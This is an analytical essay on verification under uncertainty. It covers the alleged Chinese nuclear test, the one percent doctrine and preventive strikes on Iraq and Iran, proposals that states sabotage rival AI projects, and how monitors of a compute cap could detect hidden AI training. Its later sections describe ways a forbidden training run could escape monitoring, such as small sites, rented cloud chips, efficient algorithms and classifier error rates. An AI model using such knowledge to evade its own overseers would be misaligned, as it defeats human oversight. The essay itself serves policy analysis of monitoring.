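On 11 February China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. The ministry repeated its denial after Floyd's second statement (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

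Rombach argues that if China does not respond openly, there will be "strong grounds" for concluding that it tested a device. But China also keeps its lawful weapons research secret, and would probably refuse to discuss activity at Lop Nor whether or not it had tested. Its refusal to share seismic data is slightly more suspicious, because ordinary earthquake recordings contain few military secrets. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports Yeaw's complaint that China had rejected seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. However, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department was already complaining in 2020 that China blocked access to its monitoring data. If China habitually withholds such data, its refusal to release one day's recordings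 is weaker evidence of a test.

### What could settle the question

Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Science that China's own earthquake stations must have recorded the event and urged China to release the data. Recordings from several nearby stations could determine its location and depth. The accusation would be much weaker if the event was several kilometres deep, far from the test site, or very similar to past earthquakes or quarry blasts. It would be stronger if the event was shallow, lay under a known tunnel and resembled earlier nuclear tests there. Even then, the explosion might have been chemical rather than nuclear.

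To show that the explosion was nuclear, investigators would need other evidence. American aircraft may have collected radioactive gases downwind of Lop Nor in 2020, but the most useful of these decay within weeks or months, so nobody can collect new samples now. American agencies might also have intercepted conversations among Chinese weapons scientists or photographed a containment vessel before workers installed it underground. Officials have not said whether they have any such evidence. When a Japanese reporter asked whether the conclusion relied more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence, Yeaw said he could add nothing to his earlier remarks.

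The United States protects its sources by keeping such evidence secret. If it published an intercepted conversation, for example, China could find out which line was insecure and stop using it, and the United States might then miss the next test. But secrecy leaves other governments to either trust Washington or judge the charge on a seismic signal that independent experts find inconclusive, and many remember how badly American officials overstated secret evidence about Iraq. Secrecy also helps China present the charge as a pretext. Outsiders can infer little from the secrecy, because officials might be protecting a source or avoiding the embarrassment of publishing weak evidence.

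The government could disclose more without exposing any spies. It could publish its full analysis of the Makanchi recording, since the station belongs to an international network. It could also say whether it identified the date before or after finding the signal. Finally, it could show sensitive material privately to allied experts who would be free to disagree in public.

### Talks, an experiment and proposed visits

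On 25 September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the United States and China had been holding confidential talks about China's growing arsenal, amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban. Privacy may make it easier for China to explain an accident or a lawful experiment without a public confession, but outsiders will learn nothing from the talks unless one side publishes the answers.

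Five days later, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Scientists added radioactive tracers and will use the data to check their models. The results may show more clearly what a decoupled explosion looks like, although the rock in Nevada differs from that at Lop Nor. The experiment also illustrates the innocent explanation, because a lawful chemical explosion in a tunnel at Lop Nor could have produced the 2020 signal. China has not said that it carried one out.

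Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by 6 October the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to such visits. The Biden administration had earlier invited China and Russia to send observers to Nevada, but both declined. On 9 October Kimball said that the American accusations had still not been independently confirmed. Visits could reassure each government about what the other is doing now, but they would be less useful for establishing what happened in June 2020, because China has had six years to fill in a cavity or dig new tunnels through the area.

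## Should a state act on a one percent chance of a hidden programme?

A government can reasonably take modest steps on a 1 per cent chance that an enemy has a secret weapons programme. Going to war on that chance makes sense only if the harm prevented would be about a hundred times the harm the war would cause. Under the "one percent doctrine", however, a government would respond as if the threat were certain. The doctrine takes its name from a remark that Dick Cheney, the American vice president, made two months after the attacks of September 2001.

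### Cheney's remark

In November 2001 the CIA briefed Cheney about a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, where Osama bin Laden had talked with Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. One of the scientists was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had also told the CIA that Mahmood's organisation had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons.

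Cheney responded that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was "not about our analysis". The journalist Ron Suskind reported these remarks in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

Cheney's remark is not itself a worst-case reading of the evidence, because he did not say that the scientists were probably guilty. But if a government would respond to a 1 per cent chance as it would to a certainty, it has little reason to find out which is closer to the truth. Suskind thought the doctrine separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had largely kept together.

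The doctrine is partly sound, because some losses are so large that even a small chance of them matters. If a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 500,000 people, a 1 per cent chance of one means 5,000 expected deaths, more than the attacks of September 2001 caused. Questioning a few scientists does little harm by comparison, even if they turn out to be innocent.

In *Preventive War* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that a rational government should compare the costs and benefits of attacking, and need not wait until an enemy attack is imminent. He accepted that distant threats are hard to estimate, giving Iraq's missing weapons as an example, but did not think this ruled out preventive war.

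### How likely must the threat be?

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. If it is, acting avoids a harm *H*, after subtracting the cost of the action. If the accused state is innocent, acting costs *C*. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

*H* is the harm of failing to act against a real programme, and *C* is the harm of acting when there is none. If *H* and *C* are equal, the government should act only when a programme is more likely than not to exist. If *H* is nine times *C*, it should act when the probability is above 10 per cent. For the threshold to be 1 per cent, *H* must be 99 times *C*.

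Cheney's rule, which treats a 1 per cent chance as a certainty, allows much more drastic action than the expected loss justifies. Suppose a bomb would do 100 units of damage. A 1 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 1 unit, so the government should accept at most 1 unit of damage to remove the danger. A government that treats the bomb as certain would accept up to 100. If it acted on a hundred separate suspicions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, it would hurt about 99 innocent targets.

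The formula assumes that the action always works. If it works with probability *q*, and costs *C* whether or not the state is guilty, the threshold rises to

$$p>\frac{C}{q\,(C+H)}$$

| Harm avoided if the action works | Always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times the cost | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 9 times the cost | 10% | 20% | Never worthwhile |
| Equal to the cost | 50% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

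The answer depends heavily on the estimated cost of acting. *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) quotes Posner's example of a 50 per cent chance of an attack that would cost 100. Better defences would cost 15 and reduce the expected loss to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike would cost 5 and remove the danger completely, so Posner concludes that the strike is justified. If the strike cost 40, defence would be the better choice. Governments can easily underestimate the cost by this much, since a war that looks cheap may lead to a long occupation, as it did in Iraq.

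The answer also depends on whose losses the government counts. Posner counts costs and benefits "to the nation". Suppose a strike would avert 100 units of harm if the programme existed, but would in any case cause 1 unit of harm to the attacker and 19 to the people of the attacked country. A government that counted only its own losses would strike at any probability above 1 per cent, while one that counted everyone's would strike only above 20 per cent.

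Another difficulty is that nobody can estimate very small probabilities reliably. *Invading the Moon* (Healy 2004) relays a satirical reply to Posner that puts the chance of an attack by moon men at five in a billion. Since the attack might destroy all life on Earth, an expected-loss calculation could seem to justify invading the moon. An intelligence agency may have good reason to put the chance of a threat at 30 per cent rather than 3, but it can seldom tell 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent, a difference that changes the expected loss a hundredfold.

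### Cheaper steps between doing nothing and attacking

A government usually has other choices besides attacking and doing nothing. Suppose a hidden weapon would cost 100 and a strike that always works would cost 20. With only these two options, the government should strike above 20 per cent. Now add an inspection that costs 1, finds a real programme 80 per cent of the time and never incriminates an innocent state. If the inspectors find the programme, the government strikes. If they miss it, the government suffers the full loss. The expected costs are

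| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100*p* |
| Strike now | 20 |
| Inspect, then strike if inspectors find a programme | 1 + 36*p* |

The 36 comes from an 80 per cent chance of losing 20 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. Inspection is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds about 1.6 per cent, and better than an immediate strike until *p* reaches about 53 per cent. Adding a step with a small loss therefore gives the government reason to respond to much weaker suspicions, but it needs far stronger evidence to attack at once.

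Delay weakens this advantage. If half of the inspectors' discoveries came too late to stop the weapon, the expected loss from inspecting would be 1 + 68*p*, and an immediate strike would be better if *p* were above about 28 per cent, which is still higher than the original threshold of 20 per cent.

### The risks of precaution

Cheney's rule resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments should not wait for proof before acting against serious harm. In its strongest form, the principle requires people who create a possible danger to prove that their activity is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that this version "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including inaction, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a book on unlikely disasters, Sunstein (2007)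 argued that governments must count the losses from precautions as well as from inaction.

The invasion of Iraq is an obvious example of a state acting on such a chance. Jeremy Waldron's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review of Sunstein's book in the London Review of Books, listed the consequences of the invasion as tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, civil war and a very expensive occupation. The occupation also left the United States unable to use force against other threats. A government that acts on the first 1 per cent chance may lack the means to respond to a later threat that is much more probable.

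According to another review, City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein thinks worst-case reasoning can make sense in a few situations, such as when nobody can know the probability of a disaster. This might support Cheney's rule, since the chance of a secret programme is often very uncertain, but a preventive war has its own worst case, which may be as hard to estimate. The argument favours action only if the worst result of acting is clearly less bad than the worst result of waiting. That would be true of questioning a scientist, but perhaps not of bombing a nuclear power.

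In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Stern and Wiener applied the same criticism to President Bush's September 2002 national security strategy. They warned that false alarms under the strategy could lead to needless wars, and noted that the American government often criticised the precautionary principle when others applied it to beef hormones or climate change. They proposed that a White House office review security measures in advance, as one already did for environmental rules, and consider the new dangers each measure might create.

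### Why a rational state might attack an innocent one

A state can reason carefully and still start a preventive war by mistake. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that may secretly invest in a powerful weapon and a rival that may attack before the weapon is ready. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, it can threaten to attack as soon as work begins. The first state then has no reason to invest, and the two remain at peace however large the shift in power would have been.

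The threat of attack is less effective when the investment may go unseen. If the rival never attacked, the first state would be tempted to build. If the first state always built, the rival would attack. But if the rival always attacked, building would be pointless, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, with the first state sometimes building and the rival sometimes attacking without knowing whether it has.

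The political scientist William Spaniel has described a simple version in which the rival gets no information at all about whether the first state is building. Say that building costs *k* and brings a gain *G* if no attack comes, while an attack costs the rival *C* and avoids a harm *H* if the other state is building. The rival attacks with probability *a*. The two sides are in balance when

$$a=1-\frac{k}{G}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p=\frac{C}{C+H}$$

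The second equation is the action threshold again. The rival would always attack if the first state built more often than this threshold, and never if it built less often. When *H* is four times *C*, the state builds 20 per cent of the time. Since the rival cannot tell when the state is building, four out of five of its attacks hit a state that is not. Debs and Monteiro's full model covers many rounds and allows for better information, which makes mistaken wars less likely.

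Debs and Monteiro call Iraq the "paradigmatic application" of the one percent doctrine. In their account, the attacks of September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of an Iraqi bomb and less confident that their agencies would detect one in time. The United States did not attack North Korea, whose nuclear programme was real, because North Korea could do enormous damage with its conventional weapons. This implies that a false suspicion is more dangerous for a weak state than for a strong one, because a weak state can do less damage to an attacker. Debs and Monteiro stress that explaining the decision to invade Iraq as rational does not mean endorsing it.

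Spaniel accepts much of the model but denies that it explains the Iraq war. He argues that inspectors not only gather information but also make secret work slower and more expensive by closing off the easiest places to do it, which makes a promise not to build easier to believe. By February 2003 Iraq was cooperating, and the Bush administration ignored it. Debs and Monteiro reply that Hans Blix's reports to the UN were still ambiguous then, and that American leaders also feared a future programme that they might fail to detect. Such a fear is hard to allay, because opening buildings to inspectors in 2003 could not show what Iraq would do in 2010.

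### Did the United States invade Iraq because of its weapons?

In *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), the political scientist Ahsan Butt doubts that fear of Iraqi weapons caused the war at all. He points out that the evidence for this motive comes mainly from public statements and memoirs. Officials made the statements while trying to persuade a sceptical public to support an invasion, so the statements show how the administration argued for war but not necessarily why it wanted one.

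Butt also thinks that a government worried by uncertainty would have tried harder to reduce it. Members of Congress, not the White House, demanded the October 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons. UN inspectors made more than 700 visits that winter, and Butt says the only help they got from American or British intelligence was a list of about three dozen sites, where they found nothing. The administration also rebuffed Iraqi offers to let several thousand American troops or FBI agents search the country. He thinks the United States fought a "performative war" because it wanted to restore its reputation for strength after September 2001 and only a military victory would do that.

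The administration's lack of interest in inspections is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials who believed that Iraq could hide anything from inspectors would also have ignored inspections. The refused offers are harder to explain this way, though officials may have seen them as delaying tactics. Butt concedes that the preventive explanation is difficult to rule out.

*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Joseph Stieb's review of the debate, attributes much of the disagreement among scholars to method. Those who stress security largely trust officials' stated motives, while those who stress American dominance distrust these statements and look at what the same officials had wanted since the 1990s. Both groups work from a small part of the documents. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, wrote in his memoirs that he doubted the weapons were even the principal cause. Stieb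 suggests that the desire for dominance may help explain why the United States chose Iraq, while the fear that followed the September 2001 attacks explains why it invaded when it did.

If Butt is right, the invasion was a poor test of the one percent doctrine, because better evidence of Iraq's innocence would not have prevented it. The doctrine would still have mattered as an argument, because a government that wants a war for other reasons can always find a one percent chance of something terrible, and critics can't rebut that argument by showing that the threat is unlikely.

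### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran's enrichment programme was publicly known. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The dispute was over whether Iran's leaders had decided to make a weapon.

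Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had failed to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The violation was real, but much of it concerned old activities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

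Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said that Iran had recently taken steps towards making a weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. President Trump rejected Gabbard's assessment. Israel's case did not depend on a 1 per cent chance, since Iran's stockpile was real and no civilian power reactor needed uranium enriched to that level. But the stockpile was much better evidence that Iran could make a bomb than that it had decided to. A government would have built it up whether it wanted a bomb, the ability to make one later, or material to bargain with.

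More than a decade earlier, Debs and Monteiro had argued against attacking Iran. They thought a limited strike would be costly and very unlikely to end the programme, which might speed up afterwards. In the formula, this means a high *C* and a low *q*. After the June strikes, a preliminary American military assessment put the delay at a few months, while the CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead.

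Before the strikes, inspectors had been regularly measuring Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and by November inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was or how much had survived. The strikes damaged the programme but also made it harder to judge what remained. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, in a larger war with aims beyond the nuclear programme.

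Later events may never show whether Iran would have built a bomb if nobody had attacked it. If it builds one now, the attacks may be the reason. If it does not, supporters can credit the bombing and critics can say that no bomb was coming. Leaders who order a preventive attack seldom face clear proof that it was unnecessary. Iraq was an exception because the invaders occupied and searched the country.

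### Should states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects?

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a state came close to building AI far more capable than people, it could gain overwhelming power or lose control of the system, so its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it by sabotage. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

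Under the proposal, a rival would begin by spying, then secretly disrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. If every state expected this, none would make a bid for dominance. The proposal also recommends that governments make this escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

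How likely a hidden AI project must be to justify covert sabotage can depend heavily on whether the victim would retaliate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous project would cause 100 units of harm, and that sabotage would cause 1 unit and have a 25 per cent chance of stopping the project. A government should then act if the probability that the project exists is above 4 per cent. If sabotage also has a 10 per cent chance of starting a conflict that causes another 100 units of harm, the expected harm from acting rises from 1 unit to 11, and the threshold rises from 4 to 44 per cent.

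Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the proposal in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They argued that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state may not be able to see how far a rival's AI research has advanced, and sabotage may not stop that research for long. One candidate for the red line was the point at which AI systems improve themselves with little human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the line needed to be earlier, because rivals might have too little time to respond by then.

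These objections support different conclusions. Drawing the line earlier leaves more time to act but also catches more ordinary research, which makes false accusations more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's model, large, fast and hard-to-see shifts in power lead to mistaken attacks. Clear rules and inspections would help by making projects easier to see, and a compute cap could give inspectors a limit they can measure.

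Even with a cap, breaking the limit would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. A model trained just above the strictest proposed limit might be no more dangerous than ones already in public use. Bombing the site that trained it would then prevent little harm, so the probability of a violation needed to justify the strike would be very high. A breach of the loosest limit would be more alarming, but a ten-megawatt site would need years to exceed that limit, which leaves time for less drastic steps.

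The undeclared ten-megawatt building that had received liquid-cooling equipment had a 9 per cent chance of hiding a forbidden project. Using the figures assumed earlier for a hidden weapon, that is well above the 1.6 per cent needed to justify an inspection and well below the 20 per cent needed to justify a strike when inspection is impossible. Under Cheney's rule, the government would respond as if the project were certain.

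## What would look suspicious under a cap on AI computing?

Monitors enforcing a compute cap would usually have to infer a forbidden training run from indirect signs, such as a building that uses a lot of electricity day and night or has unusually large cooling equipment. They might also find inconsistent records of chip purchases, a cluster doing work that its operator cannot explain, or a model that seems too good for the compute its developer declared. A hidden project could produce any of these signs, but so could many innocent businesses, and a lower cap would bring more of them under suspicion.

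### Electricity and cooling

Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres don't use much less electricity at night, but neither do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals or cryptocurrency mines. The mines alone could waste a lot of a monitor's time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each.

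Cooling equipment is more informative, at least for large sites. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but gives off about ten megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, although it does not show what the computers inside are doing.

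Smaller sites look more ordinary. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about one megawatt, operators commonly use chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of air conditioning found in 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly spot facilities above about ten megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and have great difficulty below that. They acknowledge that this limit rests on a single study, in which an image-recognition program missed every site under ten megawatts in a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

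Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI data centres from public sources, looks for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how relying on visible cooling can lead analysts to miss AI computing or overestimate it. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

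Even when the analyst identifies the equipment correctly, the result is approximate. Epoch thinks its estimates of the power a site's computers use are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If a monitor used this method on 100 sites whose owners had all made truthful declarations, about 20 estimates would be further off than that. If those errors fell equally in both directions, about ten honest owners would seem to have at least 40 per cent more equipment than they had declared.

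According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An inspector who expects a site to use as much power as its declared chips would need at full load could therefore wrongly conclude that some of them have been moved elsewhere.

### Chips without a known owner

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so counting chips should be easier than searching for buildings. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips could be traced to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's 5 million H100-equivalents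 at roughly a quarter of the world total.

An analyst who assumed the worst could treat the untraced chips as a hidden cluster. Even a fraction of them would be alarming, because a million H100s could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about two weeks at the rate assumed earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they offer as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

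But much of the remainder comes from how Epoch classifies buyers. It puts all Chinese buyers in one category, so none of their chips count as traced to a company. (Its totals also leave out chips smuggled into China.) Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures says that "Other" is what remains after Epoch divides sales among the largest buyers, using Nvidia's revenue statements, analysts' estimates and companies' spending. To keep its charts simple, Epoch also includes in "Other" some owners whose holdings it can estimate confidently, such as Tesla. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the category also covers small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that want their own chips and scientific laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity.

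Delays between purchase and use could also produce a gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. At that rate of shipment, a delay of six or seven weeks would leave about a million H100-equivalents delivered but not yet running. Differences in units can also create a gap. Broadcom's shipment was roughly 800,000 physical chips, so an auditor who compared a delivery list in chips with a declaration in H100-equivalents would find a discrepancy of about 1.2 million.

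A million H100-equivalents would also be hard to hide in one place. The largest known AI data centre by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million and uses 946 megawatts. The same number spread over a hundred ten-megawatt buildings would be much harder to find.

A monitor could distinguish poor bookkeeping from a hidden cluster by improving the count. Bookkeeping gaps should shrink as owners file declarations and auditors reconcile their units and dates, while chips in a hidden cluster would stay missing. A similar gap has already narrowed in the search for buildings that house AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15 per cent for the share of the world's AI chips in sites that Epoch had located. By 3 December 2026 Epoch put its coverage at 46 per cent of AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. At least part of the earlier gap was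 therefore due to Epoch's incomplete search.

Tracing a chip to its owner does not rule out a violation either, because cloud companies rent their chips to others. Epoch notes that it often cannot tell who is using a given data centre. So a forbidden training run could take place entirely on chips that every auditor considers accounted for.

### Work that the operator cannot explain

Inspectors who know where the chips are may still have to establish what they have been doing. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, which compares the time a site's chips have been running with the time its declared work should have taken. In one version, inspectors calculate

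$$\text{chip-hours explained}=\frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour}\times\text{assumed utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. Inspectors have a reason to assume a high figure, because if they assumed a low one, an efficient cheat could finish its declared work early and use the spare time for undeclared work.

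The high assumption can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s trains a permitted model for 30 days. The inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation, which good engineers commonly achieve in training, but this operator runs its chips inefficiently and manages only 35 per cent. The declared work then accounts for only 70 per cent of the chip-hours. The rest looks like 3,000 chips working in secret all month, enough for about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or six times the strictest proposed cap.

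Baker and colleagues recognise this danger. They suggest that inspectors assume a utilisation rate that operators can achieve in practice, and help inefficient operators to reach it. Otherwise officials may later treat a worst-case figure as a best estimate, as American officials did with Soviet test yields.

Some AI chips are not used for AI. National laboratories use them for scientific simulations, and film studios use them to render images. An operator could let inspectors examine the code if it is not sensitive, but a laboratory simulating weapons would probably refuse. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Unexplained work on a cluster is therefore common, and a monitor should not assume that it is an attempt to build a more advanced model.

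### Models better than their declared compute

A monitor might also test a finished model and conclude that its developer must have used more compute than it declared. The innocent explanation is a better algorithm, which gets the same performance from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that pace, a developer a year ahead of its rivals could use 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model that they would need 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match. A monitor familiar only with the rivals' methods would think the developer had far exceeded a cap of 10<sup>25</sup>.

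*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that public estimates of the computing used to train Anthropic's Claude models had typically been too high. It reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>, those estimates could have led to a false accusation. Like an honest developer, one that had cheated would credit its algorithms for its models' capabilities, so inspectors would need to check the claim, for example by rerunning part of the declared training.

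Greater efficiency also makes real violations easier to miss, because a dangerous model may need fewer chips than the monitors are looking for. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. One response is to lower the limit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although it expects this to bring more of its own models under regulation.

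### Why a lower cap brings more innocent sites under suspicion

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, but only four specify a cap: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. All but the "pause button" plan also set a lower limit above which a training run would need a licence or monitoring. The last two columns of the table show how many H100s would reach each cap in a year, at the rate assumed earlier, and roughly how much power they would draw.

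| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>22</sup> | 40 | 40 kilowatts |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | None stated | 400 | 400 kilowatts |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 40,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 40,000 | 40 megawatts |

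To break the limit within a year under the two loosest caps, a state would need a site four times as large as the smallest one outsiders can reliably see. Under the strictest cap, it could do so with equipment that fits inside one shipping container.

Monitors enforcing a low cap would therefore have to consider far more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 megawatts. The United States alone has millions of ordinary businesses with loads of around 0.1 megawatts. If monitors wrongly suspected 1 per cent of innocent sites, they would have about ten false leads among 1,000 large data centres, 200 among 20,000 smaller ones and 10,000 among a million businesses.

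A low cap would also turn more oversights into breaches. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above the capacity of 16 H100s. A university department with 24 H100s that had not heard of the rule would be in violation.

A fixed cap would cover more and more work as developers acquired more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators will have to keep raising any fixed threshold or cope with many models above it. But as algorithms improve, regulators may have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities. A limit could therefore become too low to enforce without many false suspicions, yet too high to catch some dangerous models.

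### How often would an automatic alarm be right?

A program could help sort through all this work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one designed to detect from a chip's physical behaviour whether it is training a model. The program reads nine measurements every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, but not the model or its data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The chips were training models in 867 of the runs, and in the rest they were running finished models, rendering images, mining cryptocurrency or doing other work.

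The program classified 30 seconds at a time. It correctly identified 98.90 per cent of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else (its false-positive rate). About 97 per cent of what it flagged as training was training.

The 97 per cent would not hold where forbidden work is rare. Suppose some sites have promised to run only finished models, so any training there is forbidden, and 10 of their 10,000 workloads are training runs. The table shows what happens if monitors apply the program and then a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first.

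| | Illicit workloads | Innocent workloads | Share that are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workloads | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 9.9 | 305.7 | 3% |
| Flagged by both tests | 9.8 | 9.4 | 51% |

The first test flags about 316 workloads, of which only about 3 per cent are illicit. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 32 (0.9890 / 0.0306), but the prior odds that a workload is illicit are only 1 to 999. The second test raises the illicit share to still only about 51 per cent.

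The program is much better at showing that a workload is permitted than at showing that it is illicit. If its laboratory error rates held in practice, a workload it did not flag would have about one chance in 88,000 of being illicit. Those error rates might not hold against a state that was trying to hide its work.

The 51 per cent figure also depends on the two tests making their mistakes on different workloads, which is doubtful. A power meter outside a server and a sensor inside a chip both respond to the same heavy computation, so a scientific simulation that resembles training on one may resemble it on the other. If the second test also flags half of the innocent workloads flagged by the first, about 153 of them remain under suspicion, and the illicit share rises only to 6 per cent.

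Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" ways of verifying an agreement, including devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A whistleblower's report would come from a different kind of source than a power reading, but it would lose much of its independence if the employee became suspicious only after hearing that monitors had flagged the site.

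Repeating a test has the same weakness. A chip that did innocent work around the clock would go through 2,880 half-minute periods a day, and at the average error rate the program would flag 88 of them. An analyst might count these as 88 separate pieces of evidence, even though they all came from one unusual piece of software.

A more basic problem is that training is not itself a violation under most proposed caps. The program is designed to recognise training, but a monitor needs to know whether a training run is over the limit. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,990 innocent workloads are permitted training runs. The program will correctly flag nearly all of them as training, and only about 0.3 per cent of its roughly 3,200 flags will point to illicit work. A second test for training would barely change this, even if it were fully independent of the first. The monitor would have to find out how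 large each run was and whether the operator had declared it.

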